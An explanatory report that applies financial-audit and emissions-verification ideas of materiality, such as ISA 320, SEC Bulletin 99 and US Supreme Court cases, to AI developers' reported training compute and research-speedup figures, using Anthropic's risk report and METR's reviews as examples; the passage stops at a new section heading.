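# Materiality thresholds for reported AI compute and research speedup: lessons from financial audits and emissions verification

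## What is a material error, and which AI figures are in question?

An error in a reported figure is material if its size or nature could change what a reader decides. Financial auditors developed the idea for company accounts, and verifiers of greenhouse gas reports apply a version of it to tonnes of carbon dioxide. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now produce figures on how much computation goes into their models and how much faster their research runs because AI does part of it. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to such figures, so it matters how much error is allowed in them.

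Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Anthropic also gave a private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup factor just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from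 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Suppose that the true factor was exactly 2 and that Anthropic had reported 1.97. The error would be 1.5 percent, which is less than the 5 percent of pre-tax profit that financial auditors often use as a starting point and the 2 percent that the European Union's emissions rules allow for the largest plants. A regulator following the figure's trend from year to year could ignore such an error. But if the law required outside supervision from a factor of 2 upward, the error would matter because it would decide whether the duty applied. It is also unclear whether Anthropic made an error at all, and settling that requires the auditors' terms.

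### Misstatements and opinions

A misstatement is a difference between a reported figure and the figure that the reporting rules require, whether it results from a typing error or a lie. If the rules require a company to list a building at its purchase price and it does so, the figure is not a misstatement, even if the building would now sell for three times as much.

A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change the intended reader's decision. To apply this definition, an auditor sets a materiality level, an amount above which misstatements count as material, individually or combined. If a company reports a profit of $10 million and its auditor sets the level at $500,000, a single error of $200,000 falls below it. Three such errors that all overstate profit total $600,000 and exceed it.

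ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes materiality as a concept of financial reporting first and of auditing second. This makes sense because materiality depends on what readers do with the accounts. ISA 320, the international auditing standard on the subject, lists characteristics of materiality instead of defining it. Auditors consider what readers need as a group, and they judge an error by its size, its nature or both. ICPAK, the Kenyan accountancy institute, reminds audit teams that a numerical threshold catches only errors of amount. For example, a payment that hides a bribe can be material even if it falls below the threshold.

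A materiality level differs from a legal trigger, the value at which a legal duty begins. In the imagined law on outside supervision, the trigger is a factor of 2, and the materiality level would be the size of error in the reported factor that the regulator would not overlook.

After an audit, the auditor publishes an opinion, a short statement on whether the accounts are free from material misstatement. Shareholders need one because they cannot inspect the ledgers themselves. In a favorable opinion, the auditor expresses confidence that the remaining errors, taken together, are too small to matter to readers, not that every number is correct. Verifiers of emissions reports give the same kind of opinion.

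Accountants call such work assurance, which *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from Uganda's accountancy institute (ICPAU), describes as any work that gives its recipient confidence. In reasonable assurance, the kind that a statutory audit provides, the auditor gives the opinion that the figure is fairly stated. In limited assurance, the auditor gathers less evidence and states only that nothing came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The level of materiality is the same for both, as ICAEW points out in its guidance on environmental and social figures. If that level is 5 percent, an error of 6 percent is material under both kinds of assurance, but an auditor who gives limited assurance is less likely to find it. A regulator who accepts limited assurance to save companies money therefore runs a greater risk of missing material errors.

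*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out materially significant deception. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible.

METR's reviews are perhaps the closest thing the field has to an audit opinion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. But the review judged an argument, whereas a financial auditor judges numbers under settled rules. The public also has to take much of METR's work on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic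 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Shareholders can't see the evidence behind an audit opinion either, but they can look up the rules the auditor applied.

### Why a reported figure can differ from the true one

A reported figure can differ from the true value because someone made a mistake or lied, because the measurement has limits, or because the company used a different counting rule from the one the reader assumed. Each cause needs a different remedy.

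Mistakes are the simplest case, because a correct number exists and the company has printed a different one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that May, originally contained incorrect scores for one coding test. Anthropic published the correct scores in another document on 5 August and corrected the original on 2 September. If Anthropic had printed the wrong scores on purpose, the error would have been just as large, but a regulator would have had much more reason to worry.

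Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value may lie even when everyone has measured correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from independent runs. Those runs had a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 2 to 3 percent. Epoch therefore used the usual statistical test, at the 5 percent level, to check whether the gap between each model's scores was too wide for chance to explain. With a standard error of that size, the gap has to reach roughly 4 to 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a developer whose score is 3 points above Epoch's may have done nothing wrong. More testing can narrow the range but not eliminate it, and an honest report gives the range along with the number.

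A counting rule defines what a company includes in a figure, so two figures for the same company's revenue can differ without either being wrong. In late September 2026, press reports put the yearly revenue of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at nearly 70 billion dollars. The Financial Times later reported that the company had told investors the figure was close to 50 billion. *20 miljarder dollar försvann ur AI-kalkylen*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, attributes the 20-billion-dollar gap mainly to investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, while OpenAI uses a narrower definition, and investors who adjusted for this arrived at the higher number.

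Audit rules work best against mistakes and falsehoods, because an auditor who looks hard enough can find them. They help little when the counting rule is loose. A misstatement is a departure from what the rules require, so where no rule exists, a company can choose the most flattering count without misstating anything. In that case, defining what to count would help a regulator much more than setting a stricter percentage. Uncertainty is a separate problem, because if the materiality level is 5 percent and nobody can measure the figure to within 30 percent, an auditor often can't tell whether a material error exists.

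When a company revises a published figure without saying what changed, readers cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake, got a lucky rerun or adopted a new counting rule. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed some of GPT-6 Astra's published test scores after the launch, and noted that several numbers can each be accurate under different test conditions. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a milder explanation from Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version and test set-up are still changing. Chen would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

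Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" seems to be mostly a matter of measurement uncertainty. According to Brinsa, the company's best estimate was below 2, but its public wording was firmer than its private estimate. The statement would comply with a rule that required only the best estimate, but if the rule also required the range, omitting it would be a misstatement, and quite possibly a material one.

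### The other use of "materiality"

In sustainability reporting, "material" also describes the topics a company must report on. Under the European Union's rules, a company makes a "double materiality" assessment, in which a topic is material if it could significantly affect the company's finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. A software firm may conclude that water pollution is not material and leave it out, but a chemical plant could hardly do so. Material errors are considered later, when the plant has reported its tonnes of pollutant and a verifier checks whether the figure is wrong by enough to matter.

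The materiality of topics would determine whether an AI developer has to publish a research speedup at all. The materiality of errors concerns whether reporting 1.97 is acceptable when the correct figure is 2, and percentages such as 5 percent apply only to errors. The two uses overlap when a developer omits a required figure, because auditors treat that omission as a misstatement too.

### Compute and research speedup

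Engineers count AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A developer trains a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, under a stated counting rule. A modern AI chip can perform around 10^15 operations a second at its peak. The share of peak speed that a chip reaches is called utilisation, and at 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 such chips take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than this amount poses systemic risk.

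The developer calculates the training compute figure from its records of chips and running time or from the model's design, and outsiders can only estimate it. Governments want the figure because it is available during training, before anyone can test the finished model, and because models with more training compute have generally been more capable. They may also want to know how a company divides its compute between uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this split as relatively easy for companies to track and suggests that governments collect it in confidence.

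A reported training figure also depends on whether it includes preparatory work. According to the news digest *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that training its R1 model cost 294,000 dollars and used 512 chips, and acknowledged that it had used other chips in preparatory stages. The names of measures can also mislead. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes two measures in Anthropic's material for investors. One is a compute multiplier, where 4 means that the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computation. The other, "compute efficiency", rose more than fourfold, but it measures revenue per unit of compute.

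Research speedup is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would go without. At 2x, a year's worth of research takes six months. The uplift is the speedup minus one, so a speedup of 1.1x is an uplift of 0.1. A company that does its research with AI cannot observe the same research without it, so developers infer the speedup from staff surveys, output counts and AI tests. METR has begun to make estimates from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports from METR's assessment that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI,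 and that the company's scores on an index of AI tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. None of these figures exactly measures research speedup. The 1.9 figure, for instance, compares the present pace with an earlier one, so it includes whatever else changed in between, although METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

Governments still have a reason to want the figure. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, and that policymakers can hardly judge that pace from outside because most of the research happens within the companies. According to Chan and colleagues, such data could affect decisions about what companies must report, whether the law should require a minimum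 of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds as automation advances.

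## How do financial auditors turn materiality into a number?

Auditors set the materiality level at the start of an audit because it determines how much they have to check. An auditor looking for errors of $5 million can test far fewer invoices than one looking for errors of $50,000.

Under international rules, auditors set the materiality level using the *International Standard on Auditing 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (ISA 320) and judge the errors they find using a companion standard, ISA 450. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, divides the subject similarly between *AS 2105* and *AS 2810* (2010).

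The procedure is similar under both sets of rules. The auditor chooses a benchmark, such as profit or revenue, and takes a percentage of it as the materiality level. The auditor then uses that level to set a lower one for planning the tests, and a floor below which errors are too small to record. After testing, the auditor adds up the errors, revises the materiality level if the company's results have changed, and compares the total with that level.

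### Choosing a benchmark and a percentage

If a company has revenue of $1,000 million and pre-tax profit of $20 million, an auditor who uses 5 percent of profit sets materiality at $1 million, while one who uses 0.5 percent of revenue sets it at $5 million. Both percentages are customary, but the revenue benchmark allows errors five times as large, up to a quarter of the company's profit.

The gap between the two results depends on the profit margin. Five percent of profit equals 0.5 percent of revenue at a 10 percent margin. This company's margin is 2 percent, so the profit benchmark gives the stricter level. At a company with the same revenue and a 30 percent margin, the profit benchmark would give $15 million and the revenue benchmark $5 million. An AI regulator would face a similar choice between basing a threshold on speedup and basing it on uplift, since 5 percent of a 1.1x speedup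 is 0.055, more than half of the 0.1 uplift.

Under ISA 320, the auditor looks for the benchmark that matters most to readers of the accounts. For a profit-seeking company, this is often pre-tax profit from continuing operations, but if lenders provide all the finance, they may care more about assets. The auditor also considers the industry, the company's stage in its life cycle and how much the benchmark varies from year to year. If profit is volatile, revenue or gross profit may be more suitable. At a small firm whose owner takes most of the profit as salary, the auditor can add the salary back to profit before taking the percentage.

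After an exceptional year, the auditor may replace actual profit with a "normalised" figure based on past results. If the example company usually earns $60 million, and earned $20 million this year only because a factory burned down, 5 percent of normal profit gives a materiality level of $3 million. An auditor could therefore arrive at $1 million, $3 million or $5 million for the same accounts and defend each under the standard.

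Normalised profit is easy to abuse, because every cost that the auditor adds back raises the materiality level. In its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, criticised auditors who had added back costs that recur every year, such as the gradual writing down of brands. Auditors still have to decide what counts as exceptional. In the 2025 *Annual Report and Accounts* of Brooks Macdonald, a British wealth manager, the auditor set materiality at £1,154,800, or 5 percent of adjusted profit. The adjustments removed a tax refund of £3.1 million and added back £8.7 million of costs, about half of them from buying and integrating other firms. Together, the adjustments raised the materiality level by £280,000.

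The percentages are conventions that the standards do not prescribe. ISA 320 gives two examples, 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of revenue or expenses for a non-profit body, and states that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. The PCAOB asks for "a specified amount" and gives no percentage. Accountants learn the usual ranges from firm manuals and training material. *Materiality and its Practicalities*, McWall's article for Irish accountancy students, lists 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue, 1 to 2 percent of total assets, 2 to 5 percent of net assets and 5 to 10 percent of profit after tax. McWall adds that some auditors calculate three or four of these and average them.

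The origin of the 5 percent figure is unclear, but auditors seem to have used it before standard-setters took it up as an illustration. One justification, which Audit Analytics' *Literature Review* attributes to the Journal of Accountancy, is that most investors would not change their decisions over a movement of 5 percent or less in net income. Net income is profit after tax, however, and auditors usually apply the percentage to profit before tax. Percentage limits of some kind were familiar by 1998, when Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, complained that companies were deliberately recording errors within them.

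### The lower levels that auditors work to

Auditors plan their tests around a figure below the materiality level. This figure, called performance materiality in ISA 320 and tolerable misstatement in the US standard, is meant to make it unlikely that the errors left in the accounts, including those the auditor never found, add up to more than the materiality level. Auditors often set it at 75 percent of materiality, which in the example gives $750,000 and leaves a $250,000 margin for errors the tests miss.

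Performance materiality affects the cost of an audit more directly than any other number. Auditors use it to calculate sample sizes and to decide which parts of a group to visit and which unexpected differences to investigate. McWall gives the usual range as 60 to 75 percent of materiality. Auditors are supposed to lower the figure when a company has a history of errors or weak internal checks. Three of the eight UK firms in the FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) also recommended a lower figure for the first year with a new client, when the auditor knows the company least.

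Auditors set a separate, lower materiality level for a particular item if readers would care about a smaller error in it. Examples in ISA 320 include directors' pay and, at a pharmaceutical company, research and development costs. The FRC reviewed 26 audits in 2013 and found none in which the auditor had set such a level, although firms did require more detailed work on sensitive items.

The audit of Unite Group, a British landlord of student housing, is a recent example of the use of a second level. The company's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* gives a materiality level of £59.0 million, about 1.2 percent of net assets. For everything that affects EPRA earnings, a profit measure used by property companies, the auditor applied a lower level of £10.8 million, or 5 percent of those earnings. If the auditor had used £59.0 million throughout, an error equal to more than a quarter of the year's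 EPRA earnings could have passed as immaterial.

In a group of companies, the auditor also sets a level for each subsidiary, which has to be lower than the group's level. The subsidiaries' levels can still add up to more than the group's. If the example company had four subsidiaries, the auditor might set a level of $600,000 for each, a total of $2.4 million against a group level of $1 million. Investors who met the FRC in 2017 were surprised to learn this. The practice makes sense only if errors are unlikely to reach the limit in every subsidiary at once and in the same direction.

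Finally, the auditor can set a floor below which errors are "clearly trivial" and the auditor does not have to record them. The PCAOB describes such errors as an order of magnitude smaller than the materiality level and inconsequential even when added together. An auditor who is unsure whether an error is trivial has to record it. All eight UK firms in the FRC's 2017 review set the floor at no more than 5 percent of the materiality level. In the example, 5 percent is $50,000, so it would take more than 20 errors just below the floor, all in the same direction, to exceed $1 million.

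### Adding up the errors

Suppose that the auditor of the example company finds three errors, all of which overstate profit.

The company left out a supplier's invoice for $400,000, so the auditor records the whole amount.

In a sample that covered a fifth of the sales invoices by value, the auditor found $70,000 of revenue that belonged to the following year. Under *AS 2810*, the auditor has to count the best estimate of the total error in the accounts tested, not only the error found in the sample. If the other invoices have the same error rate by value, the total is $350,000.

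The company also set aside $2 million for customers who will not pay, but the evidence supports a figure between $2.3 million and $2.9 million. The PCAOB counts the $300,000 gap to the nearest reasonable estimate as the error. If the company had set aside $2.4 million, the auditor would ordinarily have recorded no error, even if the auditor's own best estimate was $2.6 million. A wider reasonable range gives a company more freedom under this rule, which is a problem for a figure as uncertain as research speedup. As a partial remedy, the auditor has to consider whether management is biased when each estimate is reasonable by itself but all of them lean toward higher profit.

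Each of the three errors is smaller than performance materiality, but they total $1,050,000. The table shows the result under each benchmark, with performance materiality set at 75 percent of the materiality level and the floor at 5 percent.

| | 5 percent of pre-tax profit | 0.5 percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality level | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Performance materiality | $750,000 | $3,750,000 |
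| Clearly trivial floor | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Total of errors found | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Material by size? | Yes | No |

The errors amount to 5.25 percent of reported profit. An auditor using the revenue benchmark could leave them all in the accounts and still give a favorable opinion, unless their nature made them material. The auditor might not even find them, because auditors can test much smaller samples when performance materiality is $3.75 million.

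With the profit benchmark, the auditor reports the errors to management and asks for corrections. If the company only enters the missing invoice, the other two errors leave $650,000 uncorrected. That is $350,000 below the materiality level, which leaves room for undetected errors. When the uncorrected total is close to the materiality level, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do more testing or make sure the company corrects more errors.

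The materiality level can also change during the audit. Auditors often begin work before the year is over and base the level on a forecast. If the $20 million was a forecast and the company earned only $12 million, 5 percent of profit falls to $600,000, and the $650,000 of uncorrected errors becomes material. The auditor also has to lower performance materiality and decide whether the tests already done were thorough enough. Lowering the level means extra work late in the audit, so auditors have a reason to avoid it. In 2013 the FRC found that auditors did not always properly consider a revision when results fell well short of the forecast.

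### What levels auditors choose

In the United States, people outside the company rarely see the materiality level. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) used documents that the eight largest audit firms had submitted to PCAOB inspectors, covering 4,284 yearly audits of 2,150 companies from 2005 to 2015. Five percent of pre-tax profit was the most common choice, but the levels varied widely around it. Profit, revenue and assets together explained about 90 percent of the variation in the dollar amounts. Part of this reflects company size, since large companies would have large levels under almost any method. The weight of each measure also shifted with circumstances such as the company's financial performance.

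Choudhary and colleagues then estimated a normal range for each company and checked where in that range its auditor's materiality level fell. Auditors who chose levels near the top worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, the companies were also more likely to restate their accounts later. These findings are correlations. They also may not hold for all companies, because PCAOB inspectors pick audits they consider risky, although the researchers' own checks for such bias were reassuring. The link with restatements is still the best evidence here that the choice of level affects how reliable the published figures are.

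The FRC's reviews show how much the materiality level depends on which firm does the audit. For its 2013 review, the FRC applied the guidance of the six largest UK firms to an imaginary retailer with revenue of £5 billion, gross profit of £2 billion and pre-tax profit of £0.5 billion. One firm's guidance allowed a materiality level anywhere from £15 million to £200 million, depending on the benchmark and percentage used. Five of the six firms had changed their guidance in the previous two years, mostly in ways that allowed higher levels or less testing. The FRC noted that audit fees were under pressure at the time. It also remarked that the changes implied auditors thought readers' needs had changed, since the level is supposed to follow from those needs.

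Four years later the FRC reviewed eight firms and the files of 32 audits. Four of the firms in the earlier review had tightened their percentages for profit, but firms still differed widely. For a company with pre-tax profit of £100 million, four firms could set materiality about twice as high as three others could. With net assets of £500 million as the benchmark, the possible levels ran from £1 million to £25 million. Five percent of profit was again the most common choice for the UK's 350 largest listed companies. Investors told the FRC they expected no more than 5 percent, which was the bottom of the range that four of the eight firms permitted for public-interest companies.

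The FRC's latest figures, published in 2023 in *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*, come from 396 auditor's reports issued in 2021. Auditors based materiality on adjusted profit for 46 percent of the companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest listed companies. For large companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, unadjusted pre-tax profit was the most common benchmark, at 32 percent. Since 2015, auditors had come to use profit less often, and equity (roughly the same as net assets) and combinations of benchmarks more often. Most auditors set performance materiality at 75 percent or more of the materiality level, though one firm used 50 percent in over a third of its reports.

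Accounts for 2025 follow the same conventions. Brooks Macdonald's auditor set performance materiality at 75 percent of overall materiality. NCC Group's *annual report and accounts* shows that the cybersecurity company's auditor used 1 percent of revenue to set materiality at £3 million.

### Publishing the level

UK auditors have had to explain how they applied materiality since the accounting year that began in October 2012, so readers can look up these figures. The Netherlands introduced a similar rule in 2014 (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020). Still, most of the investors at the FRC's 2017 meeting said that materiality was poorly understood, and that many people wrongly believed all firms calculated it in the same way.

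Lenders seem to have paid more attention. *Audit materiality and cost of debt*, by De Ines Anton and Nguyen, covers 5,316 disclosures of materiality levels by UK and Irish companies from 2013 to 2020. Almost three quarters of the companies had a level based on pre-tax profit or adjusted profit. Companies with unusually high levels paid more to borrow, and the result also held in a comparison of the years just before and just after publication became compulsory. That comparison tests whether publication changed anything, since auditors might already have been telling lenders the level in private. Over the period, levels drifted downward and became more alike. The study cannot prove that publication caused the drift, but the drift is evidence against the fear that auditors would use their competitors' published levels as an excuse to loosen their own.

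### Judgement or a fixed rule

One argument for a fixed rule is that readers can't do much with an assurance that the imaginary retailer's accounts are free from material error if "material" might mean £15 million or £200 million. The auditor's incentives make this worse, because the company pays the auditor and a higher materiality level means less work. In one case in the FRC's 2017 review, the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) persuaded the auditor to lower the level, and the fee went up.

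Auditors also may not exercise much judgement when they are free to. In 2013, at two of the six firms, every audit the FRC reviewed used the highest percentage the firm allowed. Three firms always used their maximum for performance materiality, and a fourth did so more than half the time. Auditors at firms with wider ranges varied their percentages more, but they generally chose higher levels. At one firm, no audit used the maximum, but most used a higher percentage than was allowed at the firms where every audit did.

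One argument for leaving the number to judgement is that no single percentage works for every company. If the example company had made a profit of $1 million on its revenue of $1,000 million, 5 percent of profit would be $50,000, and the auditor would have to check a huge business for errors that hardly anyone would notice. At a company that makes a loss, 5 percent of profit has no meaning. A fixed rule would need exceptions for such cases, and someone would have to judge when they apply. American law also favours judgement. The Supreme Court wrote, in a passage quoted in the PCAOB's standard, that materiality requires "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the facts.

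The case for judgement is weaker when the intended reader is a government. Company auditors have to consider many kinds of investor, but ISA 320 treats public bodies separately because legislators and regulators are often the main readers of their accounts. In audits of public bodies, law and regulation influence the materiality level. Unlike shareholders as a group, a regulator that knows which decision it will base on a figure can say in advance how much error it will accept.

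For companies, the FRC does not support a blanket 5 percent level, but it wants auditors who go above 5 percent of profit to justify it, and readers can see the result in the published report. This leaves auditors some flexibility while making a loose level embarrassing. It would work less well where the auditor's report stays confidential, as much of the evidence about AI developers does.

A fixed rule also lets managers learn how large an error they can get away with. *Qualitative audit materiality and earnings management* (2013) found that companies about to miss analysts' profit forecasts were more likely to raise their profit by reducing their tax expense when the reduction was smaller than the materiality levels auditors typically use. Publishing the level, as UK auditors do, also gives managers a good idea of next year's, so auditors cannot rely on size alone.

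## When does a small error count as material?

American courts decide whether an error is material by its effect on the reader, with no percentage threshold. The Supreme Court set the wording of this test in 1976, in a takeover case, and has since rejected two proposals for a simpler rule. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied the test to errors in company accounts, after the SEC's chairman complained that companies were keeping deliberate errors below the customary 5 percent. The test also matters for AI figures because some AI laws forbid "materially false" statements.

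### The Supreme Court's test

The 1976 case was *TSC Industries v. Northway* (the opinion is on FindLaw). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC from its founder's family and placed five nominees on TSC's board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares). Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued the day before the shareholders met, because the document asking for their votes left out facts about National's control and the value of the offer. The shareholders approved the sale.

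A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because companies that feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's test, a fact counts as material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it weight in their vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Northway did not have to prove that anyone would have voted differently.

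The total mix includes what readers already know. The document did not mention that National's president also chaired TSC's board, but it stated that National owned 34 percent of TSC's shares and that its nominees held five of the ten board seats. The Court therefore refused to treat the chairmanship as obviously important.

The value of the offer was harder to judge. TSC's bankers had valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each, although the market price was $5.25. The lower court calculated that the bankers' figure cut the premium on TSC's ordinary shares from 22 percent to 2 percent. The companies replied that the premium was still 14 percent if shareholders compared the offer with share prices in early October, when the terms were set. So whether the omission hid the loss of nearly the whole premium depended on which day's prices a reader used.

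In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988, also on FindLaw), the Court considered events that might never happen. The company Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been in contact with Combustion Engineering about one since 1976. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and investors who had sold after the first denial sued.

Basic wanted the Court to rule that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court answered that any rule making a single fact decisive will cover too many cases or too few. It preferred to consider both the probability of the event and its magnitude. If a share trades at $30 and a merger would pay $46, a one-in-five chance of the merger is worth about $3.20 a share, more than a tenth of the price. The Court did not prescribe this calculation, but it shows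 why an investor may care about an event that will probably not happen.

Basic's side also argued that secrecy protects negotiations. The Court replied that this may affect when a company has to disclose information, but not whether a false statement matters to investors. Similarly, an AI developer can have a good reason to redact a figure from its report even if the figure is material.

The most recent of the three cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). According to the investors who sued, Matrixx made about 70 percent of its sales from a cold remedy called Zicam and had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It did not disclose the reports while predicting that revenue would grow by 50 percent and later by 80 percent. When the press reported that the US drug regulator was looking into the complaints, the share price fell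 by about 12 percent.

Matrixx argued that investors did not need to know about the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court rejected this argument by 9 votes to 0 (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). According to the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels, in *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, the Court reasoned that medical experts, regulators and courts often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may reasonably do so too. Whether the reports are material depends on their source, content and context. The Court added that in many cases investors would not consider such reports material.

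A significance test, such as the one Epoch AI used to compare test scores, helps a reader judge whether chance could explain a difference, but it doesn't measure how much the reader could lose if the difference is real. Investors in a company that got most of its sales from one product had reason to worry long before anyone could prove that the product was harmful.

### Bulletin 99 and the 5 percent rule

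Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, discussed small errors in company accounts in his speech *The "Numbers Game"* (1998). Share prices had become very sensitive to analysts' profit forecasts. Levitt had read about a large company that missed its forecast by one cent a share and lost more than 6 percent of its market value in a day. CFO's *Misreporting Results* (1998) describes a finance chief who warned an analyst that his company might fall 1 to 3 cents short. The analyst kept the forecast unchanged and told the finance chief that he could "move the numbers around and make it".

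Some companies recorded errors on purpose and kept them under a percentage ceiling so that they could call them immaterial. Levitt knew of a Fortune 500 company that cited a ceiling of 6 percent of earnings to defend a significant error its auditors had pointed out. He asked why companies "work so hard to create these errors" if the errors were too small to matter, and he told his staff to write guidance on the subject.

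The SEC's staff accounting bulletins set out the interpretations that its staff follow when they review company accounts, but they are not formal rules of the Commission. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) opens with a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4 percent and earnings per share by 2 cents. Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent.

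The staff rejected that reasoning. They accepted 5 percent as a first step in judging an error, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". In their example, the errors overstated earnings per share by 2 cents, or 4 percent, which means the company reported 52 cents instead of 50. If analysts had forecast 51 cents, the errors would have made the company appear to beat a forecast it had missed.

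The factors in the bulletin that can make a small error material include hiding a missed forecast, breaching a loan agreement, raising managers' bonuses, concealing an unlawful transaction and misstating the results of a division that investors regard as important. The staff also consider how precisely the item can be measured. They cite the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, for the view that the same error may be material in unpaid bills but trivial in an estimate of what a lawsuit will cost. By the same reasoning, a regulator might accept a larger error in a research speedup than in training compute, which a developer can calculate from its records.

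Companies also cannot offset one material error with another. If a company overstates revenue and expenses by the same $30 million, its profit is correct, but readers who follow its sales are misinformed. An AI developer would also misinform readers if it reported its total compute correctly but counted a tenth of it as serving customers when it was used for research.

### Losses, trends and legal limits

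An error that turns a loss into a profit can be tiny relative to a company's revenue. Suppose the company in the audit example, with revenue of $1,000 million, lost $100,000 but reported a profit of $100,000. The $200,000 error is 0.02 percent of revenue, and an auditor who set materiality at 0.5 percent of revenue would allow errors 25 times as large. A threshold of 5 percent of reported profit would be $5,000, which is too low to be workable. Under Bulletin 99, the auditor can skip the choice of benchmark and ask whether the error would mislead readers into thinking the company made money.

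An error that turns a small loss into a small profit would not matter to some readers. A long-term investor may see little difference between a loss of $100,000 and a profit of the same size, since either means the company roughly broke even. Under the bulletin, the change of sign is a reason to examine the error closely, but it does not by itself make the error material.

An error that hides a change in trend matters to readers who compare one year with the next. Suppose a company's profit fell from $20 million last year to $19.7 million this year, but the company reported $20.1 million for this year. The error is about 2 percent of profit, well within the customary limit, but it is larger than the actual change and turns a 1.5 percent fall into a 0.5 percent rise.

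If the company had overstated profit by 2 percent in both years, the reported trend would have been right even though each figure was wrong. An error distorts the trend when it starts, stops or changes size between the two reports. Readers who follow a trend therefore need the company to measure the same way every year. An auditor who checks each year separately against a 5 percent limit can miss an error that distorts the trend.

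When a regulation sets a limit, whether a small error matters depends on how close the correct figure is to that limit. A bank that must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its assets might report 8.05 percent when the correct figure is 7.95 percent. The capital figure is wrong by little more than 1 percent, but the bank is breaking the law. If the correct figure were 12 percent, an error of the same size would make no difference to the regulator. A small error can likewise matter for a developer whose training compute is just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

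Loan agreements can also make a small error material, because lenders often require a borrower to keep certain ratios above a minimum. The SEC staff give the example of an error in inventory (goods in stock) that hardly affects profit but pushes the company below the required ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. The lender could then demand repayment. An auditor who compared the error only with profit would miss this, so auditors need to know which limits apply to a company before deciding which errors are small.

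### Deliberate errors

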